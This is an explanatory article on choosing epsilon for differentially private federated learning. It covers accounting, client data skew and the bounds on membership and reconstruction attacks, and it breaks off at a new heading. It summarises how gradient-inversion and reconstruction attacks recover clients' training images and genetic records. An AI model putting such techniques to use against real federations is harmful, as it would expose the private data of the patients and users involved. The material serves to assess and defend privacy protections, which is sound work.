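# Choosing the Privacy Budget Epsilon in Federated Learning When the Clients' Data Distribution Is Unknown

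## What does a practitioner set when choosing epsilon in federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many parties, called clients, who keep their data to themselves. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines the changes from all clients. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result reveals little about any one contributor, and in practice it is achieved by adding random noise during training. The practitioner sets the strength of this guarantee by choosing a number, epsilon (ε), called the privacy budget. A smaller ε means that the model can reveal less, but it usually also makes the model less accurate. The practitioner is often not allowed to look at the clients' data when choosing ε, because federated learning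 was adopted to keep that data private.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term "federated learning" and described federated averaging, its most widely used training algorithm. In each round, the server draws a random fraction of the clients, called the cohort, and sends them the current model. Each client then runs stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on its own examples. For each small batch, it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and moves the model's weights a little the other way. After one or more passes over its data, the client sends its new weights to the server. The server averages the clients' weights in proportion to their numbers of examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round. In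 a simpler variant, FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient and sends that. In the original experiments, letting clients do more work between messages cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which matters a good deal for phones on slow connections.

The raw data never leaves the device, but each client computes its update from that data, and the update can reveal it. McMahan and colleagues give a simple example: in a model with one input per vocabulary word, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient show which words its user has typed. Neural networks mix their inputs more thoroughly, but an attacker can sometimes still recover them. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack on networks with a fully connected first layer, in which each neuron is either active or inactive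 for a given image. If only one image in a batch activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient yields the image exactly. The attacker subtracts the image's contribution, which leaves other neurons with only one unrecovered image, and repeats the process. A server that only read honest updates from one FedSGD round recovered 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128.

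It is less clear how far such results apply to deployed systems. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of attack, which starts from a guess and adjusts it until its gradient matches the one the client sent. They judged reconstruction improbable against modern image classifiers and object detectors, even when a client trained on one image at a time. The two findings are compatible because the cascading attack needs a particular first layer and a single raw gradient, while Valadi and colleagues studied only images and excluded attackers who had already learned what the clients' images tend to look like. They also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local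 weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, and the project went no further.

The server is only one possible observer. Every client in a cohort also receives the intermediate model, and the finished model may go to anyone.

### What ε and δ bound

Differential privacy limits what all these observers can learn by limiting how far the output may depend on any one contributor. Take a randomised algorithm M, and two datasets D and D′ that are adjacent, meaning that they differ in one unit, such as one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair and every set S of possible outputs,

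Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Changing one unit of the data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. If ε and δ are both zero, the output cannot depend on the data, so the model learns nothing from it.

A survey technique from 1965 gives a simple example of ε. Each respondent to a sensitive yes-or-no question tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 3/4, and a person whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. The larger probability is three times the smaller, and the same is true for "no" answers, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential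 Privacy*, points out that people accepted this protection long before anyone had defined ε. Researchers can still estimate the share p of the population that would truthfully say yes. The expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 40% of yes answers points to a true share of 30%.

The allowance δ is needed because training a model with Gaussian noise cannot reach δ = 0. It has to be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of units in the dataset, because an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025, *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*). Gaussian noise does not fail that catastrophically, because where the stated ε does not hold, a somewhat larger one does (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023, *How to DP-fy ML*).

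### Whose data, and hidden from whom

A value of ε is meaningful only for a specified unit of data, so the practitioner must also choose that unit. Example-level privacy protects a single training example, while client-level privacy (often called user-level in the literature) protects everything one client holds. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) uses the client as the unit for a phone-keyboard model, because one person may contribute thousands of words and type the same secret several times, and hiding each occurrence separately would not hide the secret.

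An example-level guarantee implies only a weak client-level guarantee. If each client contributes at most k examples, ε grows to kε, and δ grows even faster. In a case with k = 20, Ponomareva and colleagues show that an example-level guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ becomes a client-level guarantee of ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Anyone who wants client-level protection does better to train for it directly.

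Adjacency, the rule for when two datasets count as differing in one unit, has two common definitions. Under add-or-remove, one dataset has a unit that the other lacks. Under replace-one, both datasets have the same size, but one unit has different contents. If an algorithm adds up numbers between −1 and 1, removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing −1 with 1 changes it by 2. A replace-one guarantee is therefore roughly twice as strong for the same ε, so ε values under the two definitions are not directly comparable.

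The practitioner also decides whom the clients must trust. In central differential privacy, the server sees every client's update and adds noise to the combination, so the guarantee protects clients against everyone except the server. In local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise before sending its message that anyone could safely see it, but accuracy usually suffers badly. Distributed differential privacy relies on secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. *DisAgg* (2026) explains that each client adds only a share of the noise, and the shares add up to what a trusted server would have added. Secure aggregation works on whole numbers, so in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021), clients round their updates and draw noise from a discrete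 version of the Gaussian distribution. The sum of this noise behaves almost exactly as the theory requires.

The choice of trust model can change the reported ε by orders of magnitude without any change to the algorithm. Suppose each of n clients clips its update to length at most C and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. For someone who reads one client's message, ε is roughly proportional to C/s. For someone who sees only the sum, the noise has standard deviation s√n, because the variances of independent noise add up, while a single client can still move the sum by no more than C. A local guarantee of ε therefore corresponds to a central guarantee of roughly ε/√n. With 10,000 clients, a local ε of 50 and a central ε of 0.5 can describe the same messages with the same noise. This scaling is less accurate for large ε, and both figures must use the same adjacency. Cyffers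 warns against preferring the central figure just because it is smaller, since it depends on trust in whoever computes the sum. Noise shares are appealing because of the same scaling, since each client needs to add only 1/√n of the noise that local privacy would require for the same ε.

### Clipping, noise, sampling and accounting

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave example-level training its standard form, DP-SGD. One step runs as follows.

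1. Draw a random batch, taking each example independently with probability q, the sampling rate.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip: if a gradient is longer than the clipping norm C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and divide by the expected batch size.
5. Move the weights against this noisy average.

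The number σ is the noise multiplier. Clipping has to come before averaging because a neural network's gradients have no natural upper limit, so a single unusual example could outweigh any fixed amount of noise. After clipping, no example can shift the sum by more than C, and noise proportional to C masks that shift.

DP-FedAvg, from McMahan and colleagues' work on keyboards, applies the same steps to whole clients. The server includes each client in the cohort with probability q. Each sampled client trains locally for any number of steps, subtracts its starting weights from its final weights, and clips the difference, so C now bounds the influence of all the client's data. The server adds up the updates, adds the noise, and divides by the expected size of the cohort. Dividing by the actual size would let one client's presence change the divisor as well as the sum. The method can also weight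 clients by their number of examples up to a cap, beyond which more data doesn't increase a client's weight. The noise in the averaged update has standard deviation σC divided by the size of the cohort. *Differential Privacy*, a documentation page for the federated learning framework Flower, gives the same formula.

Every step reveals a little, and training takes thousands of steps. The accountant is the calculation that adds up the loss. The crudest one sums the epsilons, so 100 steps at ε = 0.1 come to 10. Two facts allow a much better bound. Random noise partly cancels over many steps, so the total grows more like the square root of their number. And an example that enters a step only with probability q is at risk only that often, which shrinks the cost of the step by roughly a factor of q. Abadi and colleagues combined the two in their moments accountant and showed that, for ε in a certain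 range, it suffices to choose

σ ≥ c · q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / ε,

where T is the number of steps and c a constant. Four times as many steps call for twice the noise; half the ε calls for twice the noise as well. For a sampling rate of 1%, a noise multiplier of 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, their accountant gives ε = 1.26, where the best earlier method gave 9.34.

The table shows how the quantities interact in client-level training, using figures that McMahan and colleagues computed in 2017. Current privacy accounting methods would give somewhat lower values of epsilon. In each row, δ is 1/K^1.1, where K is the number of clients, or roughly between a third and an eighth of 1/K.

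| Clients | Expected cohort | Noise multiplier | ε after 1 round | ε after 1,000 rounds | ε after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 7.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 8.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 187.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 1.95 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Raising the cohort from 1,000 to 10,000 makes the noise in the average ten times smaller, which helps the model, but it also increases epsilon, as the third row shows. When the population is very large, extra rounds add almost nothing to epsilon.

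Accountants have kept improving. Ponomareva and colleagues compare two for a million examples, batches of 5,000 and a noise multiplier of 1. After one pass over the data, an accountant based on Rényi divergence, a successor to the moments accountant, gives ε = 1.2, while one that tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss gives 0.59. After 100 passes the two values are proportionally much closer, at 4.95 and 4.62. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on a software library for private training, says that tighter calculations improve accuracy without weakening the privacy guarantee, because they permit less noise for the same ε.

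What counts as a step depends on the unit of privacy. According to the notes in Vector Institute's *Source code for fl4health.privacy.moments_accountant*, each server round is a step under client-level privacy, while each batch a client processes is a step when clients run DP-SGD on their own examples. In the second case, a client's total is the number of rounds times local passes per round times batches per pass. With 100 rounds, two local passes per round and 50 batches per pass, there are 100 steps in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

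The favourable figures assume that every unit enters each step at random and independently. Phones take part when they are charging and on wi-fi, so a server cannot draw a clean random sample from them. Many centralised training pipelines also break the assumption, because they shuffle the data and go through it in order. Ponomareva and colleagues call it common, though inaccurate, to train that way and report ε as if the sampling had been random. For phones they point to DP-FTRL, which needs no random sampling and correlates the noise across rounds so that part of it cancels. Google has trained production models with it.

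### From a target to a noise multiplier

A practitioner using DP-SGD sets a sampling rate, a clipping norm, a noise multiplier and a number of steps. The accountant then computes ε from δ and all of these settings except the clipping norm. In a worked example in Opacus, Meta's library for private training, a sampling rate of 1%, a noise multiplier of 1 and 300 steps give ε = 2.39 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

A practitioner usually starts with a target ε and solves for the noise needed to meet it. In Meta's *Source code for opacus.accountants.utils*, a function takes a target ε, a target δ, the sampling rate and the number of steps, and returns a noise multiplier. It doubles a trial multiplier until the accountant's ε is at or below the target, then repeatedly halves the search interval until ε is within 0.01 of the target. In practice, training at ε = 2 means training with the noise this search returns.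 DeepMind's *Source code for jax_privacy.accounting.calibrate* (2025) can instead hold the noise fixed and return the number of updates, or the batch size, that uses up the budget. If the noise required for ε = 1 is too high, a practitioner can therefore train for fewer rounds or use a smaller cohort before giving up on the target.

The accountant requires the number of units, because the sampling rate depends on it. DeepMind's functions also accept the largest number of examples any one user contributes, but they have no input for what the examples contain. They don't take the clipping norm either, because the noise is already expressed as a multiple of it. The clipping norm therefore doesn't affect ε, and the practitioner has to choose it on other grounds.

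### Phones, hospitals and unequal data

In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or sensors, and there may be millions of them; in cross-silo learning, they are organisations, usually fewer than a hundred according to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022). The same target ε has very different consequences in the two settings. With client-level privacy and a noise multiplier of 1, sampling 1,000 of a million phones, a rate of 0.1%, leaves noise of C/1,000 in each coordinate of the averaged update. If ten hospitals all take part in every round, the noise is C/10, a hundred times as much. Their sampling rate is 100%, so they gain no privacy from sampling, and the same number of rounds uses far more of the budget.

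For hospitals, however, the whole client is seldom the natural unit of privacy, because a hospital's participation is usually known and it is the patients who need protection. Each hospital can instead run DP-SGD over its own records, protecting each record (or each patient, if one person has several records). The noise it must add then depends on how many records it has. A batch of 100 is a sampling rate of 0.1% for a hospital with 100,000 records and 10% for one with 1,000, so the smaller hospital must add much more noise for the same ε and number of steps.

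Such differences in size are called quantity skew. Label skew means that clients differ in which classes they hold, as when one hospital sees mostly tumours and another mostly fractures. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) also lists feature skew, where the inputs themselves vary from client to client, as scans from different machines do. Researchers often simulate label skew by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how uneven the mixes are. As α approaches zero, each client ends up with a single class. *FederatedFactory* (2026) reports that standard federated averaging then collapses, even without added noise, because the clients' updates pull the shared model in conflicting directions.

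Skew in the clients' data does not change the privacy guarantee once the practitioner has fixed the sampling rate, the noise multiplier and the number of steps. The inequality that defines differential privacy covers every pair of adjacent datasets, however unlikely, and Sarwate and colleagues stress that it describes the algorithm independently of the data. A practitioner can therefore promise clients an ε without ever seeing their data.

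Accuracy has no such guarantee because it depends on the clients' data. Clipping removes more signal when the clients' updates are longer. A clipping norm that is too low shortens useful updates, and one that is too high adds unnecessary noise. The right value depends on the data, though adaptive methods can estimate it privately during training. The noise is also smaller relative to the average update when the clients' updates point in similar directions. Two federations with the same number of clients, cohort size, rounds and noise multiplier will have the same ε, even if every client in one holds a fair sample of all the classes and every client in the other holds only one class. The practitioner can calculate the noise needed for ε = 2 before any client has trained, but that calculation doesn't show whether the model will be good enough to use.

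## What does a given epsilon stop an attacker from learning?

Differential privacy limits how successfully an attacker can infer whether a client took part or what the client's records contain. Clients are more likely to ask about these risks than about how far their data can change the probability of an output. The same ε can protect one secret weakly and another very well, mainly because some secrets have more possible values than others.

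### Deciding whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a model was trained on a particular record or client, called the target. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez et al., 2024) describes the attack as a hypothesis test. The training data was either D or D′, where D′ is D plus the target. The attacker knows both datasets and the training algorithm M, but not the random noise. The attacker answers "member" if the output of M lies in some set S, and "non-member" otherwise. The false-alarm rate α is the probability of answering "member" when the target was absent, so α = Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. The miss rate β is the probability of answering "non-member" when the target was present, so 1 − β = Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

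Applying the inequality that defines differential privacy to S, and then to all outputs outside S with the datasets swapped, gives two constraints:

1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ and 1 − α ≤ e^ε · β + δ.

Adding them gives 2 − (α + β) ≤ e^ε(α + β) + 2δ, so the two error rates together come to at least 2(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1). Researchers often measure an attack by its advantage, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, or 1 − α − β. It is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The bound on the errors becomes

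advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

If the target is as likely to be a member as not, the attack's accuracy is (1 + advantage)/2. When δ is negligible, this accuracy is at most 1/(1 + e^−ε). The table gives this maximum, along with the highest detection rates that the two constraints allow at low false-alarm rates.

| ε | Highest accuracy at even odds | Highest advantage | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | Highest detection rate at 0.1% false alarms |
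|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 46.2% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 76.2% | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 96.4% | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.5% | 99.75% | 40.3% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The last two columns matter more than the accuracy, which counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. Suppose a model is trained on data from 1,000 patients with the same disease, in a region of 100,000 people. One attack misses 12% of the patients and raises a false alarm for 12% of everyone else, so its even-odds accuracy is 88%. It flags 880 patients, but also 11,880 people who were never in the data, so only 7% of those it flags are patients. Another attack misses 60% of the patients but raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of everyone else. Its even-odds accuracy is only 70%, but it flags 400 patients and just 99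 others, so anyone it flags very probably has the disease.

With δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that someone is in the training data by at most e^ε. A 1% suspicion can rise to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, 6.9% at ε = 2 and 80% at ε = 6. These limits hold for any mechanism with the stated ε. An attacker usually learns less from a model trained with DP-SGD, and a practitioner can calculate DP-SGD's own trade-off curve when turning a security target into a privacy budget.

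### Guessing what a record contains

Suppose the attacker already knows that a record is in the training data, and knows everything in it except one secret with k equally likely values. The possible datasets now differ by a replacement, so ε has to refer to replace-one adjacency. With δ = 0, the chance of a correct guess is at most

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1).

To see why, let p_i be the probability that the attacker guesses i when the true value is i. If the true value is instead j, the attacker still guesses i with probability at least p_i/e^ε, because replacing one record cannot reduce the probability by more than a factor of e^ε. For each true value, the probabilities of all k guesses add to 1. Summing over the k possible true values gives k ≥ P + (k − 1)P/e^ε, where P is the sum of all the p_i. The attacker's overall chance of success is P/k, and rearranging the inequality gives the bound.

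This limit can't be improved in general, because randomised response, the coin-toss survey method, reaches it exactly. In the version Cyffers describes for k possible answers, a respondent tells the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the other answers at random.

| Secret | Equally likely values | Blind guess | At most, for ε = 6 | At most, for ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
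| Yes/no attribute | 2 | 50% | 99.75% | over 99.99% |
| Nine-digit number, five digits known | 10,000 | 0.01% | 3.9% | 69% |
| Nine-digit number, nothing known | 1,000,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 45,000 |

At ε = 10, an attacker may be 22,000 times as likely as a blind guesser to name the right nine-digit number, but will still almost always be wrong. A blind guess at a yes/no attribute is already right half the time, so a much smaller factor is enough for near certainty. In Cyffers's example, a respondent at ε = ln 3 reports a yes/no answer truthfully 75% of the time, but a favourite emoji, out of 3,790, less than 0.1% of the time. Reporting the emoji truthfully 75% of the time requires an ε of about 9.3.

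How well a large budget protects a secret therefore depends on how little the attacker already knows about it. Identity numbers often contain a region or year of birth, and the middle row shows how much a few known digits help the attacker. Protection can also differ between fields of the same record. A model trained at ε = 6 may protect a patient's insurance number but still reveal a yes/no diagnosis.

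The choice of δ also matters when the secret has very many possible values. With δ included, the same derivation gives a ceiling of (e^ε + (k − 1)δ)/(e^ε + k − 1), which is never below δ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the ceiling for the nine-digit number rises to about 1 in 96,000 at ε = 6 and 1 in 31,000 at ε = 10. If the stated ε refers to add-or-remove adjacency, replacing it with 2ε gives a safe figure when δ = 0.

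### Reconstructing records from trained models

In a neural network, the secret may be a whole image, and the attacker may have only the model's weights. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who knows the training algorithm and every training record except one. For logistic regression and similar models, this attacker can solve for the missing record exactly. For image classifiers, the attacker trains many models, each on the known data plus a different spare image. The attacker then uses the resulting pairs of weights and images to train a second network that reconstructs an image from a model's weights.

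The second network closely recovered handwritten digits and small photographs from classifiers trained without noise, even when the training set held 50,000 other photographs. The attack worked almost as well when the spare images came from a different collection than the missing one, so an attacker doesn't need to know the clients' exact data distribution. When Balle and colleagues trained the digit classifiers with clipping and Gaussian noise, the attack failed even at a large ε, and the models lost very little accuracy. At stricter settings, the second network produced realistic but wrong digits.

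Their theory suggests that this was more than a weakness of the attack. Let κ be the probability that the best guess made without seeing the model is close enough to the truth to count as a success. Under ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, no attack succeeds with probability above κ·e^ε. For k equally likely secrets this bound is e^ε/k, which is nearly the same as the earlier bound when k is large, but useless for a yes/no attribute once ε passes 0.7. Unlike the earlier bound, it also covers near misses, such as a blurred but recognisable face. If the attacker knows little about a record with d dimensions, κ shrinks exponentially as d grows, and an ε that grows more slowly than d keeps the chance of reconstruction negligible. Somebody still has to decide how close a guess must be to count as a success. Balle and colleagues call this a policy question, and give the example of a photograph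 in which only the car's number plate is sensitive.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, derived a much tighter limit on the attacker's success rate directly from the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps. Their attacker has a shortlist of candidates, one of which is the missing record, and sees the noisy gradient from every step. The attacker subtracts the known records' contributions and picks the candidate whose gradient best lines up with what remains. With ten candidates drawn from photographs, this attack succeeded almost as often as the new limit allows at ε = 1, 10 and 100. The earlier theory gave no useful limit at 10 or 100. For longer shortlists and larger ε, the attack's success rate fell short of the limit, and it is unclear how much of that gap a better attack could close.

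They also found that ε alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction. With ε fixed at 4, 100 training steps and ten candidates, the attacker's success rate could be at most about 20% when the sampling rate was 1% and 35% when it was 99%. Their attack reached about 15% and 32%, respectively. The general formula gives a limit of 86%. So a small hospital that uses a tenth of its records in each batch may be easier to attack than a large one that uses a thousandth, even if both train for the same number of steps and report the same ε.

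*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) takes a similar approach, calculating a lower limit on the attacker's reconstruction error from the noise and sampling rate of every step and from samples of the data distribution. If the practitioner cannot set aside one of the samples, a declared upper limit on the spread of the data can replace it, which keeps the error limit valid but makes it looser.

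### What the server, other clients and users see

These attackers see more than some participants in a federation. The server receives every sampled client's update or, under secure aggregation, only the sum of the updates. The bounds above apply to the server only if the clients add the noise themselves, because a central ε does not limit what the server learns.

Other clients can compare the model versions they receive each round, and they know their own contributions. If the averaged update already contains the noise, the stated ε applies to these clients, because the accountant computes ε for an attacker who sees the output of every step. But if each client adds a share of the noise, colluding clients can subtract their own shares, and the remaining noise gives less protection than the stated ε.

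Users of the final model see only its weights, or perhaps only its predictions. The same ε also limits what they can learn about the training data, and they usually learn much less than it allows. Hayes and colleagues compared an attack on the final weights with one on the gradients from every step, this time without giving the attacker a shortlist. At large ε, the gradient attack's errors were orders of magnitude smaller. But even the gradient attack began to work well only when ε was between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for photographs.

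Balle and colleagues found that reconstruction from the final weights failed when the attacker did not know the starting weights, even with five million practice models. A client who joined the first round knows the starting weights, but an outside user normally doesn't. Hiding the final weights and only answering queries helped much less. An attacker who saw just the model's raw scores on a few hundred images reconstructed the missing record almost as well as one who had the final weights.

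### Do large budgets protect anyone in practice?

At ε = 7, the membership bound allows an attacker to be right 99.9% of the time. Companies still use budgets of that size, and the best known attacks on the resulting models often do little better than guessing. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes the attacks' weak performance to real attackers knowing less than the standard definition assumes. That definition covers an attacker who knows every record but one, even on the dataset that is hardest to protect. The paper instead assumes an attacker who knows a pool of 2n records and that a random half of them formed the training set, but not which half. It calls the resulting guarantee practical membership privacy. This guarantee has its own parameter, which replaces ε in the same bound on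 the attacker's accuracy, 1/(1 + e^−ε).

The practical parameter is never larger than ε when δ = 0, and it can be far smaller, because uncertainty about the other records hides the target much as added noise does. In one example, an algorithm that picks an option from a list at random, favoring good options, has ε = 7.5 but a practical parameter of 0.1, which limits the attacker to 52.5% accuracy. For the average of 100 records with Gaussian noise, the practical parameter stayed below 0.9 when ε was 10 or more, which limits the attacker to about 71% accuracy. Similar records were easier to protect, and a spread-out population was more likely to contain an outlier that an attacker could spot.

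These examples differ greatly from federated training, as none involves a neural network trained over many rounds. Some of the simulations used datasets of only six records, because the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of records. The averages used δ = 0.01, which equals 1/n for 100 records and is far too loose for a real guarantee. Lowy and colleagues advise against replacing differential privacy with their definition, since an attacker's uncertainty can shrink as more information is released. In a federation, that uncertainty may be small from the start. If nine of ten similar hospitals shared what they knew, they would already have most of the training data.

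*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows another weakness in the experiments that make large budgets look safe. They usually measure an attack's success over a whole dataset, so they miss the most exposed records. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical algorithm that only reveals whether one particular person is in the data. That person gets no privacy, but over the whole dataset an attack's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most one divided by the number of records, so on a large dataset the algorithm looks almost perfectly private.

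Real models show the same pattern in a milder form. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained without noise on a random half of the same 50,000 photographs, and measured how often an attack detected each photograph at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The rate over the whole dataset was 4%, but for the most exposed photograph it was 99.9%. The exposed photographs were mostly mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as one of a boat on land. By analogy, an average may be least representative of clients whose data is unlike everyone else's.

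The same experiments also provide the best evidence for large budgets. Aerni and colleagues compared DP-SGD with five defences that have no formal guarantee, attacking records designed to be as exposed as possible. One DP-SGD model reached 91% accuracy with an ε above 10⁸, which guarantees nothing. The attacks' detection rates were at least 5.5 times as high against defences of similar accuracy. Clipping and noise evidently make attacks harder even when ε is far too large to be informative. However, the attacker saw only the final model, and when the researchers raised DP-SGD's accuracy to about 92%, it also failed to protect the most exposed records.

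Lowy and colleagues' theory avoids the flaw that Aerni and colleagues criticise, because its inequality must hold for every record in the pool. The algorithm that reveals one person's membership would not satisfy it. The theory averages over the rest of the training set, so a practitioner who relies on it assumes that the attacker knows little about the other clients. A practitioner who relies on a low average success rate also assumes that no client's data is unusual, which is hard to check when nobody may look at the data.

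### Recent attacks on federated models trained with noise

Few studies have directly tested federated models. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026) reports membership attacks on federated language models. The attacks did little better than guessing in early training rounds, but their success rose and then levelled off as the model converged. Models trained with noise leaked less than the one trained without it under all three attacks. An epsilon of 3 gave the best overall protection, and lowering it to 1 brought no consistent improvement. The results are averages over many records, so they do not show whether the most exposed people benefited from the lower epsilon.

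The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) ran a more adversarial test, in which it invited the public to act as the central server and attack federated models trained on genetic data. In the main membership task, four clients trained models to predict the seed colour of soybean plants with no noise, with ε = 200 or with ε = 10. The models memorised a great deal because each plant had 125,767 genetic markers and each client had at most a few hundred plants.

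*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) reports the results of the entrant with the best overall membership score. In this attack, the server queries each client's model, colludes with one client, and has access to that client's records. A final classifier combines the outputs of seven simple attacks with the model's error on a record, then assigns the record to a client or to none. On 73 test records, the classifier was right 53% of the time without noise, 38% at ε = 200 and 25% at ε = 10. Random assignment would be right about 26% of the time.

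Bertoli also measured detection at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, using the colluding client's 13 members and 103 non-members. The combined attack found 46% of the members when no noise was added, 31% at ε = 200 and none at ε = 10. A simpler attack based only on the model's error found 92% without noise but none at ε = 200, so a practitioner who tried only that attack would have thought ε = 200 was safe. These figures are only rough, because each of the 13 members changes the rate by almost eight percentage points. The protection at ε = 10 was also of little use, because the models trained with that budget barely learned the task in Bertoli's simulation of federated training.

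The organisers' own account is less favourable to differential privacy. NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) reports that the most successful membership attacks worked about as well at ε = 10 as at ε = 200 or without noise, and that the best attack on the most exposed client succeeded 80% of the time. While preparing the models, the organisers had found that lowering ε destroyed accuracy before it stopped membership attacks. These results seem to conflict with the steady decline Bertoli reports. This may be partly because NIST highlights the strongest attacks and the most exposed client, while Bertoli follows one attack across all clients. A few dozen test records per client are too few to resolve the disagreement.

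Reconstruction was harder, as the theory would suggest, but the noise was not the main reason. Attackers tried to recover about 30 genes that together identify more than 80% of the individuals. On the soybean data they got fewer than 10% right, with only modest differences between ε = 5, ε = 200 and no noise. On a second dataset, of dogs, the budget made no difference. The organisers gave the dog problem separately to Anthropic's model Claude and to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Both adapted the attack to how the genes were encoded, and accuracy rose to as much as 40%. Another entrant had built a highly successful attack with an unmodified GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Practical attackers, against whom a large ε seems sufficient, are therefore becoming more capable, while the limits that follow from ε and δ hold for any attacker.

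## How is a security target turned into a value of epsilon?

A practitioner might decide that an attacker who gives a patient a 1% chance of being in the training data should not be able to raise that probability above 10% by studying the model. This security target consists of an attack (membership inference), a secret (that the patient is in the data), the attacker's prior p (1%) and the highest tolerable posterior r (10%). The posterior is the attacker's probability for the secret after seeing the model. Once the practitioner has also fixed the unit of privacy and the adjacency rule, a short calculation gives the largest acceptable ε.

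### From a prior and a tolerated posterior to ε

By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing an output are the prior odds multiplied by a ratio: the probability of that output with the target in the data, divided by its probability without the target. Under pure ε-differential privacy (δ = 0) with add-or-remove adjacency, this ratio is at most e^ε for any fixed set of other records. An attacker who doesn't know the other records has to average over the possibilities. The limit of e^ε survives the averaging if the attacker's beliefs about the other records are the same whether or not the target is in the data. Under this independence assumption,

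posterior odds ≤ e^ε · p/(1 − p).

The posterior therefore stays at or below r if

ε ≤ ln[ r(1 − p) / (p(1 − r)) ].

For p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the fraction in brackets is 11, so ε can be at most ln 11, or about 2.4. For p = 0.1 and r = 0.2, the fraction is 2.25, so ε can be at most about 0.8. The 20% target is stricter because it allows the attacker's odds to rise only 2.25-fold, rather than 11-fold.

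The formula is the membership case of a theorem in *Prior-itizing Privacy* (Kazan and Reiter, 2023), which was written for agencies that publish statistics. Kazan and Reiter warn that the independence assumption can fail for data with a network or hierarchical structure. If a hospital enrols whole families, for example, a relative's record also contains information about the target, and the model may reveal more than the formula allows. Making the family the unit of privacy would address that case.

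If the attacker already knows that a patient is in the data and wants to learn the diagnosis, the formula applies unchanged only when ε is defined under replace-one adjacency. Under add-or-remove adjacency, the odds can change by a factor of up to e^(2ε), so the practitioner must halve the values of ε, to about 1.2 and 0.4.

The security target covers only what a person's own record adds to an attacker's knowledge. No choice of ε stops an attacker from learning about people in general. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026), a paper from the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, gives the example of Alice, a long-term smoker. A study showing that smoking causes lung cancer raises an attacker's estimate of the chance that Alice has the disease, even if she was not in the study.

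### What if the practitioner doesn't know the prior?

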